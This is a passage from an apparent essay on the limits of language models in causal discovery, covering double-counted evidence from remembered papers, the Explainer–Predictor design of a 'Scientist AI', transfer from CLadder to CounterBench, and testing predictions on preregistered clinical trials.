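An analyst who uses a language model's remembered results can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives odds of 40 to 1 for X → Y because its training data included a paper about the ten coin trials in which Y agreed nine times. If the analyst uses these odds as the prior and then updates on the same ten trials, the odds become about 1,600 to 1. The same mistake could happen with the immune-cell data of Sachs et al., since most language models have probably been trained on text about the results.

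According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), Wu and co-authors argued in 2025 that language models should only support causal discovery and never decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. The rule is sensible when data can settle these questions. Otherwise the answer depends on a prior, and one that favors short programs isn't obviously more reliable than one based on a language model's summary of what experts have written. Researchers can at least report how much the answer changes without the language model's suggestions.

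### A Scientist AI that learns mostly from text

The rule Wu and co-authors propose is difficult to apply to a Scientist AI. In the 2026 design, the Explainer generates hypotheses and the Predictor evaluates them, but the Predictor would itself be a neural network trained largely on text. If the literature is wrong about a cause, both components may have learned the same mistake. Only the direct measurements and computations that enter the data as facts provide an independent check.

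Ordinary programs could make up for some of the weaknesses that ReplaySCM reveals. The Explainer might suggest variables and small changes to a theory, while a search program finds mechanisms that fit the measurements exactly. This would work best for problems with few variables, because the search becomes much harder as their number grows.

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor about interventions with generated examples, but what it learns may not transfer to questions from a different generator. Four models that Clarke and colleagues trained on 4,000 CLadder questions scored only 59% to 72% on CounterBench. Even if CounterBench has faults of its own, developers should test the Predictor on questions from a generator not used in its training, including questions where the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer.

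Developers could test what the system has learned about real causes by asking it to predict the results of clinical trials that finish after its training data end. They should choose the trials from a public registry before the results are known, because a test based on published articles would reward a system for predicting that nearly every treatment works.
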